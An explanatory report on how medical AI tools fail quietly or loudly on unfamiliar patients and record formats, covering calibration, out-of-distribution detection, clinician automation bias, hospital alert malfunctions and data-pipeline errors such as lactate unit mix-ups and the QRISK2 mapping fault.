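# Quiet and loud failure of medical AI on unfamiliar records and patients

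## What quiet and loud failure mean

Medical AI systems use information about a patient, such as laboratory results, a scan or a doctor's notes, to produce a diagnosis, a risk score or a summary for a clinician. They tend to make more mistakes on patients and records unlike those they were trained on. A loud failure is easy to notice because the software stops with an error message, declines to answer, attaches a low-confidence warning or prints something absurd. A quiet failure, which many papers call a silent failure, is a wrong output that looks normal and carries no warning.

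Suppose a hospital uses a tool, built from adult records, that estimates how likely a patient is to need intensive care within a day, and the tool receives the record of a two-year-old. It fails loudly if the software checks the age field and returns a message that the tool is for adults only. The nurse then calls a paediatrician. It fails quietly if nobody built that check and the tool processes the record as usual. The child's heart rate is 130, which is ordinary in a toddler but worrying in an adult. The record has no blood pressure, so the tool fills the gap with the average from its adult training data, a step known as imputation. It then displays a risk of 34%, and nothing on the screen distinguishes this score from similar ones that adults on the ward get every day.

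The tool is no use to the child in either version, but in the first the nurse knows there is no score to rely on. Ordinary software often fails in the first way without much planning. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that many classic bugs surface when a program compiles or throws an exception at run time, while machine-learning systems tend to fail silently. A trained model calculates a number from any list of numbers of the right length, whether the list describes a pensioner or a toddler, so someone has to add a check if the system is to withhold a score.

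### Unfamiliar data

The child's record is an electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on a patient, made of coded fields, measurements and free text. A model's training distribution is the range and mix of cases it learned from. Here, those cases are adults from particular hospitals, where staff treated them and recorded their data in particular ways. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the data the model is used on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) give the typical causes in medicine: changes in who the patients are, how doctors treat them, or how staff collect the data.

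*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome holds, as when a hospital starts to admit older adults but a given set of measurements still means what it did before. In a semantic shift, the relation itself changes. The toddler shows that this can be hard to see from the data. If the tool never reads the age field, a heart rate of 130 is a familiar input whose meaning has changed, and inspecting the heart rate alone would not reveal the change.

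A shift is a change in a whole stream of patients, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single case unlike the training distribution. An OOD input can appear even when the stream has hardly changed. Far-OOD inputs differ greatly from the training data, and near-OOD inputs differ only slightly. For a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) classes scans of the heart and abdomen as far-OOD and brain scans with strokes or tumours as near-OOD. In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), which uses intensive-care records, near-OOD can mean a different age group from the same database, and far-OOD means a different database.

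The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is partly a convention. Gutbrod and colleagues classify CT scans of the same patients' brains as near-OOD, although the diagnoses do not change, because a classifier trained on MRI could well be unreliable on them. The near cases matter more for quiet failure. A technician may well notice a heart scan in a queue of brain scans, but a two-year-old's record has the same fields and units as an adult's. Zadorozhny and colleagues concentrate on near-OOD patients because they are harder to detect and more relevant to practice.

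Large language models make the boundary harder to draw. These models learn to predict the next word from very large collections of text, and hospitals can use them to read and write free text such as clinical notes. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so it is often unclear whether a given note is OOD.

### Scores and thresholds

Most of the evidence on these failures comes as four numbers, which take some arithmetic to explain. Suppose the risk tool from the example scores ten adults. Four of them later need intensive care, and their scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six do not, and their scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

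The hospital has to choose an operating point, the score at which the tool raises an alert. At 0.6 the tool catches three of the four patients who deteriorate, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test catches, is 75%. It correctly clears five of the other six, which is a specificity of 83%. Lowering the operating point to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 50%.

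AUROC is the chance that a random patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a random patient who does not, so it does not depend on the operating point. The ten adults make 24 such pairs (four times six). The deteriorating patient has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A tool with a good AUROC can therefore still fail at the bedside. If ten children's scores came out half as high but in the same order, the AUROC would still be 0.79. The highest score would be 0.45, below the operating point of 0.6, so the tool would raise no alerts and its sensitivity would be zero. Each score would look like an ordinary low score.

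### Four possible outcomes

In this report, an alert is a finding about the patient, while a flag is a warning about the model's output. Flags are usually based on confidence, a probability or score meant to show how likely the model's output is to be correct. Confidence is easy to confuse with risk. For example, if a tool with a cut-off of 0.5 gives a child a 34% risk of intensive care, it predicts "no intensive care" with 66% confidence.

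Abstention means that software withholds an output and passes the case to a person when the confidence is below a threshold. An OOD detector instead scores how much a record differs from the training data and flags records that score above a threshold. With either method, each output falls into one of four categories. The counts below are for an invented tool that handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong.

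| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | Ordinary success (810) | False alarm (90) |
| Output wrong | Quiet failure (40) | Loud failure (60) |

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) sorts image classifications this way in its benchmark and defines a silent failure as an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score. In the invented example, a clinician receives 850 outputs without a flag, and 40 of them, nearly 5%, are wrong. The developers can reduce that number by making the model more accurate or by flagging more of its outputs, but more flags mean more false alarms. If they flagged every output, no failure would be quiet, but the flag would carry no information and the tool would be of no use.

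"Flag" has to include anything that reveals the error, even the absurdity of the output itself. A tumour outline that falls outside the body is obviously wrong without a warning. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) uses "silent failure" for the more worrying kind of outline, which is anatomically plausible but wrong and can lead to a missed finding or a needless biopsy.

Nor is every unfamiliar case a wrong one. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested models that trace organs and lesions on scans. Distribution shift lowered their accuracy clearly on average, yet the models still traced some of the shifted scans well, and they failed on some scans from the same distribution as the training data. An OOD detector will raise false alarms on the unfamiliar cases that a model handles well, and it will miss familiar-looking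 cases that the model gets wrong. (Whether "false alarm" is a fair name is arguable. An adult tool might score a toddler correctly by luck, and few paediatricians would object to the flag.)

### Why good calibration does not rule out quiet failure

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record: of the outputs with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct outputs, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

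$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

A well-calibrated tool can still fail quietly, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy only on average. If a tool is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and reports 90% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is useless for finding the 100 errors, because it is the same for every case.

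An average can also hide poor results for a whole group. Say 950 of those 1,000 patients are adults and 50 are children, and the tool is right for 874 of the adults and 26 of the children. That still makes 900, so the constant 90% is perfectly calibrated overall, even though the tool is right for only about half of the children. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), put this kind of overall match, "mean calibration", at the bottom of a hierarchy for risk models because it requires only that the average predicted risk equal the observed rate of events.

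Calibrating a model at each confidence level does not identify the bad outputs either. Of the outputs a calibrated model gives with 95% confidence, one in twenty is wrong. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) explains that the best calibration score comes from mixing right and wrong answers in the stated proportion, although detecting failures requires separating them. In its experiments, two training techniques, mixup and label smoothing, reduced the overall calibration error but made errors harder to tell from correct answers. The paper also describes a way to improve both calibration and failure detection.

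Failure detection depends only on whether wrong outputs get lower confidence than right ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) shows this with two simulated models that give identical answers to 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence is its true chance of being right. The second model's confidence is the same chance squeezed into the range from 90% to 100%, so 10% becomes 91%. Their calibration errors are 0.02 and 0.45, but they detect their own mistakes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82 each (here, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one). Flagging every answer below 50% confidence catches none of the second model's mistakes, but raising its threshold to 95% flags exactly the same cases as the 50% threshold does for the first model.

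The gap also appears in medical tasks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods got about 77% of cases right, but its uncertainty scores identified its errors with an AUROC of only 0.584. For questions about medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that one confidence measure was among the best at ranking errors on 11 of 12 models but among the worst calibrated on several of them. The paper recommends choosing a confidence measure based on how it will be used. A hospital that sets a threshold for abstention needs good ranking, while one that shows the confidence figure to clinicians needs good calibration.

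### Loud to whom?

Avižienis et al. (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish signaled failures, where the system warns its user, from unsignaled ones. They also note that different users of one system may perceive the same failure differently, which matters in a hospital.

A range check in the software can catch the two-year-old's record before anyone sees a score. If it doesn't, the clinician at the screen may still notice the error, depending on their experience. A paediatrician might distrust the 34% immediately, while a junior doctor covering several wards at night might not question it. Some errors appear only when an auditor compares several hundred scores with what happened to the patients, and others stay hidden. For example, if the score is too high, the team may treat the child early and the child may do well, which could also have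 happened if the score were correct.

Whether a failure is quiet also depends on where the warning is displayed. If the software writes a low-confidence warning to a log file but the ward's screen doesn't show it, the failure is loud to the engineer who reads the log and quiet to the nurse. In this report, "quiet" without qualification means quiet to the person who acts on the output, at the moment they act, because that person's action affects the patient.

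The word "silent" causes some confusion here because it has different meanings. For Avižienis et al., a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, which a clinician waiting for a score would soon notice. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define a silent trial as running an AI system inside the hospital's real operational systems without affecting patient care. They also call it a "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation". Researchers withhold the outputs from clinicians and compare them with what happens to the patients.

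Such a trial can expose errors that would have been quiet on the ward. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On test images from the original dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, the sensitivity 100% and the specificity zero, because the model marked every kidney as obstructed. A clinician looking at one of those results would have had little reason to doubt it, but the research team could see that all 523 were the same. Much of the problem came from the image format, which was JPEG in the original data and PNG in the trial. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUROC back to about 0.85, but at an operating point fixed in advance,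 the model still correctly identified only about three in ten of the unobstructed kidneys.

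## Why an unnoticed error does more harm

A faulty tool harms patients only when somebody acts on its output, so the harm depends on more than how often the tool is wrong. For a single fault, it is roughly a product of five factors:

$$\text{harm} = N \times e \times u \times D \times h$$

N is the number of patients the fault affects each day, e is the added error rate (how much more often those patients get a wrong answer than they would without the fault), and u is the chance that nobody catches a given error in time. D is the number of days until someone discovers the fault and stops it, and h is the average harm from an uncaught error.

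Quietness raises u, because the clinician has no cue to doubt the output, and D, because nobody reports a fault they haven't noticed. It can also raise h, because a reassuring result may end the search for a diagnosis, while a blank one leaves the question open. It has no effect on N or e, since a tool that is wrong about half of the toddlers on a ward is wrong about them with or without a warning on the screen.

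For example, suppose a tool reads X-rays from 10 children a day, one of whom has the finding it looks for. The tool's sensitivity in children is 0.5, so it misses one child with the finding every two days. For simplicity, assume that a clinician reading by hand would never miss the finding and that nobody checks the tool's answers (so u is 1). The tool will have missed one child if the hospital discovers the fault in 2 days, and 200 if discovery takes 400 days.

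The hospital could instead set the tool to refuse every child. Clinicians would then do 10 manual readings a day and avoid half a missed finding a day, which is 20 readings for each missed finding avoided. At five minutes a reading, that takes an hour and forty minutes. Most people would spend that time to find a tumour, though perhaps not to find a hairline fracture that heals by itself. If the clinicians found only 90% of cases, they would avoid 0.4 misses a day, and each would take 25 readings.

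Quietness can raise u only as far as 1, so if clinicians already overlook half of a tool's errors, overlooking all of them would at most double the harm. D has no such limit, and in the example it makes a 200-fold difference. However, D matters only when a fault repeats. If one strange record produces one wrong score, there is no continuing fault to discover, and quiet and loud failures differ only in u and h.

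### Alerts that stopped and alerts that misfired

Some of the best evidence on how long quiet faults last comes from software much simpler than AI. Many hospital record systems show alerts based on rules that people write by hand, such as "if the patient has taken this drug for a year and has had no thyroid test, show a reminder". These rules don't learn from data, but the record system can log every alert, and the logs record both quiet and loud faults in the same hospital.

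Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used normal days to estimate how many alerts the system should have produced, and compared that with the actual number.

| Alert | Fault | Who noticed | Duration | Wrong alerts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Stopped for new patients | An investigator, by chance | About 39 months | 9,774 missing |
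| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stopped | Investigators studying the logs | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
| Reminders across the whole system | Appeared for the wrong patients | Many users, immediately | A few days | 859,182 extra |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Appeared for patients already on them | Users, almost immediately | 19 days | 69,592 extra |

The amiodarone alert failed because the drug's internal code changed in November 2009 and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and their reminders, so the daily count declined gradually. In February 2013 an investigator tried to demonstrate the alert, and it did not appear. That led the team to graph all 201 active alerts, and they noticed the gap in the lead-test alerts. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the lead rule, apparently by accident, and the conditions could never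 be true. Someone then removed them, also without a record, before the team noticed the fault.

The faults that produced extra alerts were much harder to overlook. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. Even when users noticed a fault quickly, it could take time to diagnose. They complained about the antiplatelet alert almost at once, but the technical teams needed most of three weeks to find the cause, a drug-classification service that had broken when its server restarted.

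The loud faults in the table account for about five times as many wrong alerts as the quiet ones, so the argument that the quiet ones are worse depends on u and h, which these counts leave out. A doctor can dismiss a mammogram reminder for a baby boy in a second, but nothing prompts the doctor to order a lead test when the alert for it is missing. It is plausible that the quiet faults do more harm, but Wright and colleagues did not measure harm to patients. One alert can appear several times in a visit, so there are fewer affected patients than missing alerts, and some doctors will have ordered the tests anyway.

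The same paper includes a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. The sample was not representative, but 27 of them had seen at least one such malfunction. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites, and ongoing testing at only nine. User reports work well for alerts that misfire but badly for alerts that go missing. They can fail even when users notice a problem. At Brigham and Women's, clinicians often knew about a malfunction while the developers and safety leaders did not. In the formula, such clinicians reduce u for their own patients but leave D unchanged.

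A later series shows much the same split. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults from several organisations, most of them in rules that ignored how a patient takes a drug. One rule recommended blood-level monitoring for cyclosporine, which makes sense for transplant patients who swallow it but not for people who use it as eye drops. Users overrode the alert and left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected the rule. Comments also exposed two other false alarms.

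Another rule reminded doctors to offer smokers a drug to help them quit, unless they already had one. When a nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market containing the same ingredient as a stop-smoking pill, the system counted the spray as treatment for smoking and suppressed the reminder for patients who had it. No user complained. One author happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check. The series does not report how long each fault lasted, so it supports the 2016 findings on how people discover faults, but not on how long discovery takes.

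### Discovering faults in AI tools

There is less evidence for AI systems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 public incidents from many uses of AI. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alarm went off, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Detection took minutes or hours for some classes of failure and months for others. The dataset favours incidents with documented harm, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often AI fails silently in general.

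Any such list also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, however carefully it is compiled. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one AI agent system, notes that its records contain only failures that eventually stopped being silent. The longest-lasting failures may still be going on unnoticed. The figures of 39 months and 850 days from Brigham and Women's have the same limitation, since they come from faults that somebody found.

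Clinicians may not notice that a tool is wrong even when they see how their own patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 physicians, each of whom treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug as more effective in the first group (69.5 against 51, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both).

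In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, but 118 physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two labels. The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may be sensible for someone with no other knowledge. Doctors in practice know something about the disease and can see much more than a label. But they often learn the outcome weeks later, or it goes to a different doctor, which makes it harder to learn from.

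User complaints may not fill the gap for chatbots either. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with general-purpose chatbots and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. They then substituted answers from newer models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible. If medical chatbots behave similarly, better models will reduce e without doing much for u or D. (Some of those users may have noticed the error and simply left.)

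### How often clinicians accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

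More recent experiments mostly find smaller effects, but few find none, and some of the figures need careful interpretation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did so. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who were given correct advice. The 14 points therefore combine the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

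*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) offers the cleaner comparison. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Their treatment decisions were correct 50% of the time when they saw a wrong AI prediction, compared with 62% when they worked without AI.

Three other studies come close to measuring u itself, because clinicians gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions with answers from a language model that cited its sources. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) tested a model that classifies throat disease from sound. *Psychological Factors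 Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* studied dermatologists.

| Study | Clinician right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | Clinician wrong, AI right: took the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 14% (82 of 569) | 10% (139 of 1,384) |
| *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* | 24% (24 of 102) | 39% (94 of 240) |
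| Chanda and colleagues | 35% (17 of 48) | 64% (110 of 171) |

The clinicians who were best at resisting bad advice also benefited least from good advice. Three studies of different tasks can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a low u is partly a sign of clinicians ignoring the tool. With a u of 35%, about 70 children in the example are missed instead of 200, still far more than the one missed when the hospital finds the fault in two days.

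In practice u is probably higher than these figures, because they cover only clinicians who had already reached the right answer, and many tools show their output before the clinician has formed a view. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 participants, mostly nurses, saw the case and the recommendation together. They accepted 50% of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones and learned after every case whether the AI had been right.

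A wrong answer is also harder to resist when it looks well supported. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were initially right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated them as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, one would expect such a result if u depends on how normal an error looks.

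A tool can still do more good than harm overall. Accuracy in that study rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers corrected and 23 spoiled. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. But the balance depends on e. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, AI advice led experts to correct 29 assessments and spoil 38. Time pressure did not make experts spoil assessments more often, though the resulting errors appeared to be larger. Good average results on familiar patients therefore give little assurance about unfamiliar ones, because e rises when the tool is used on them.

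A hospital might ask a second AI system to do the checking. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested AI agents that call other software. The agents recognised a problem in 91.3% of trials when the software returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned corrupted data with no error message. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong.

### Does a warning on the screen help?

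An obvious remedy for errors that look normal is to display the tool's uncertainty, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw an uncertainty score beside each classification of a blood cell, and they still agreed with a wrong classification in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which were falsely reassuring. The scores didn't eliminate the problem, and with five experts and no comparison group, the study can't show whether they reduced it.

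A larger trial had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Importantly, the researchers derived the case ratings from three other language models, so the warning did not come from the model that made the error. Deliberate errors probably made the test easier, though, because other models can spot a planted mistake more easily than one they would make themselves.

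The most obvious loud failure is to withhold the answer. Jabbour and colleagues tried this too, replacing wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Developers often assume that a clinician who sees such a message will act as if the tool didn't exist. That was only partly true:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
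| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the prediction prevented the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. For patients who needed a treatment, withholding it was about as bad as showing a wrong prediction. The clinicians may have read "defers" as "found nothing", even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen for other conditions may have distracted them. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, misses were only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among newcomers. Training might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

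This raises the number of readings clinicians must do to avoid one missed finding. Suppose the clinicians who take over the ten children in the example miss 42% of findings, as in the last column. The tool misses 0.5 findings a day and the clinicians would miss 0.42, so refusal would avoid only 0.08 a day. Each missed finding avoided would then take 125 readings instead of 20. X-ray readers surely miss less than 42% in practice, since the study used difficult cases, but the benefit of refusal still depends heavily on the accuracy of the person who takes over.

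### Too many warnings

Warnings also compete for clinicians' attention. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted 3.7 million alerts that interrupted clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. Staff overrode about 95% of the most frequent ones and 75% of the rest. One alert, meant to prompt nurses to arrange an assessment for patients with suicidal thoughts, appeared 141,431 times, and nurses took no action on 98% of those occasions. Diagnoses such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list triggered the alert, even when the patient was in hospital for something else.

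Most of those overrides may have been correct, since a nurse who dismisses an irrelevant reminder has done nothing wrong. But people who dismiss nearly every alert will eventually dismiss one that matters. Because of this alert fatigue, how loud a warning is depends partly on how many other warnings there are. If a clinician closes a flag without reading it, u stays about where it would be with no flag. An OOD detector that flags many harmless cases can therefore lead clinicians to ignore its true warnings.

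### When a loud failure is worse

The claim that quiet failures do more harm compares the same error with and without a warning. A hospital usually faces a different choice, between showing an answer that may be wrong and withholding it. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, and d the average harm from withholding it, which includes the delay and any mistakes the clinician makes alone. Withholding is better when

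$$p \times u \times h > d$$

If a tool is wrong for one child in five, clinicians overlook half of its errors, and each overlooked error does 50 units of harm, then showing its answers does an average of 5 units of harm per child. The tool should withhold its answer if a specialist can look at the scan the next morning and the delay does only 1 unit of harm. But if the child may have a bleed in the brain, it is 3 a.m., and nobody in the building can read the scan, the delay might do 20 units of harm, and an answer that is right four times in five is better than none. A quiet error can also be too small to matter, as when a tool reports a risk of 12% instead of 11% and the patient's care is the same either way.

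Instead of refusing to answer at 3 a.m., the tool could show its answer with a prominent warning that it has never been tested on children. This would lower u without causing the delay, but only if clinicians see such warnings rarely enough that they still read them.

Failing quietly is most harmful when the fault repeats, no one checks each case independently, and someone competent could have taken over if they had known. A tool designed for adults but used on a children's ward in the daytime meets all three conditions. It repeats its mistakes with every similar child, and a paediatrician is nearby to take over. The argument that unnoticed errors do more harm is much weaker for a single odd record in an emergency department at night.

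## How an unfamiliar record format becomes a plausible wrong input

The amiodarone reminders in Boston stopped because a drug's internal code had changed. Predictive models also depend on such codes, often hundreds of them. Before a model can run, ordinary software called the data pipeline has to find the right entries in the patient's record and turn them into a list of numbers. When a hospital keeps its records in a format the pipeline's developers did not expect, the pipeline may stop with an error message, but often it carries on and gives the model a wrong number that looks plausible.

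### One lactate result, step by step

Lactate builds up in the blood when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. A healthy person has about 1 mmol/L, and 6 mmol/L is a sign of serious illness. Suppose a model estimates the risk of dying in hospital from lactate alone. (Real models use many inputs, but one is enough to follow.) It calculates the log-odds of death and converts them into a risk:

$$\text{log-odds} = -4 + 0.9 \times \text{lactate}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

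A patient with a lactate of 6 has log-odds of 1.4, or a risk of 80%. Suppose this patient is in a second hospital, which has just installed the model.

The second hospital's laboratory files the result under its own local code, such as LAC_ART. The pipeline looks the code up in a table that maps local codes to a standard vocabulary (usually LOINC for laboratory tests). If the code isn't in the table, a strict program stops, while a more relaxed one keeps the rows it recognises and drops the rest without a message. This is sensible because a hospital record contains thousands of codes that the model doesn't need, and an error for each would make the pipeline unusable. But the same rule also drops any code the model needs that is missing from the table.

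The mismatch can be as small as a missing decimal point. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) examined research datasets in which a disease, measurement or drug had a prevalence of 0%. In the heart-failure dataset, most of these zeros arose because diagnosis codes were written without the decimal point, for example 4280 instead of 428.0.

If the code matches, the pipeline converts the units. Some laboratories report lactate in mg/dL, and 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. If a result of 54 mg/dL arrives and the pipeline ignores the unit, the model receives a lactate of 54, which no living patient has, and shows a risk of 100%. Somebody will probably notice. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the result is really 6 mmol/L but is labelled mg/dL, the pipeline divides it by nine, and the model receives 0.67, a healthy person's lactate, and shows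 a risk of 3%. Wrong labels do occur. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for converting health records, and one of its datasets had a column of temperatures labelled Celsius whose values looked like Fahrenheit.

The pipeline then applies a time window, such as the first 24 hours after admission. A blood test has at least two times, when a nurse takes the sample and when the result reaches the record. In a public sample of 100 patients' records from Boston, Yang and colleagues found that information became available later than the event for 71% of timed entries. If the pipeline expects the sample time but the new hospital supplies the result time, a sample from hour 23 can appear to date from hour 25. The pipeline then discards the reading of 6 and uses an earlier reading of 2, so the predicted risk is 10%. It raises no error because it is designed to discard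 results dated after the window.

If no lactate result remains after these steps, the pipeline imputes the average from the training data. If that average is 1.8, the log-odds are -2.38, and the screen shows a risk of 8.5% for a patient whose risk is 80%.

Finally, many models need scaled inputs, which give each value as a number of standard deviations from the training average. The imputed 1.8 is the average, so it becomes 0, which is one way a corrupted number can raise a model's confidence. Scaling can also cause errors by itself if someone recalculates the average and standard deviation from the new hospital's patients. Suppose they were 1.8 and 1.2 in training but are 3.0 and 1.5 at the new hospital, where patients are sicker. A lactate of 6 is two standard deviations above the new average, so the model treats it like a 4.2 in training, and the predicted risk falls to 45%.

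### A mapping error in general practice

British GPs use QRISK2, a statistical model that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, to decide whom to treat. In April 2016 TPP, which makes record software for GPs, found code-mapping errors in the version of QRISK2 built into its software. According to a notice published by Pulse, a magazine for doctors, scores since 2009 might be wrong if the calculator had filled in its fields from the patient's record. Scores were unaffected if the doctor had cleared the fields and typed the data in, so the fault was in how the software filled in the fields, not in the model.

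The British regulator, the MHRA, said that scores could have been too high or too low and that the overall risk to the affected patients was low. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). NHS England (2017) later offered practices £6.50 per affected patient towards the cost of reassessing them. The fault had lasted up to seven years, longer than any of the Boston faults.

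### When a blank changes its meaning

Models need imputation because most patients lack many tests, and a model that required complete records would hardly ever run. Filling a blank with the average can work tolerably well if blanks arise for the same reasons as in the training data. At the first hospital, a blank lactate usually meant that no doctor saw a reason to order the test, so the patient was probably not in shock, but at the second hospital it can mean that the pipeline failed to read the result.

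Developers often add a missing-value indicator, an extra input that records whether a value was absent. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which predicted catheter-related bloodstream infections at a Belgian hospital, found that the presence or absence of data can be informative about a patient's outcome. It also warns that indicators assume data go missing in a consistent way, and that changes in practice or policy can break this assumption. In the lactate example, an indicator would make the error worse. If the model had learned to subtract 0.5 from the log-odds when there is no lactate result, the patient's displayed risk would fall from 8.5% to 5%.

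*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) examined a case with many blanks at once. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on data from 400 patients at a hospital in India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out patients from the same hospital, which suggests the dataset was very easy. Eniolade then ran them on 97 patients from Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs did not exist in the Boston data, so the pipeline filled each with the median or most common value from India. The AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58.

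The models also used conformal prediction, which lets a model return both possible answers, or neither, when it is unsure. One model, a logistic regression, still returned a single answer for all 97 patients. It was right for 23.7% of them, the same share as had the disease, so labelling every patient as diseased would have been equally accurate. Another model, XGBoost, returned no answer for just over half of the patients, so its failure was partly loud.

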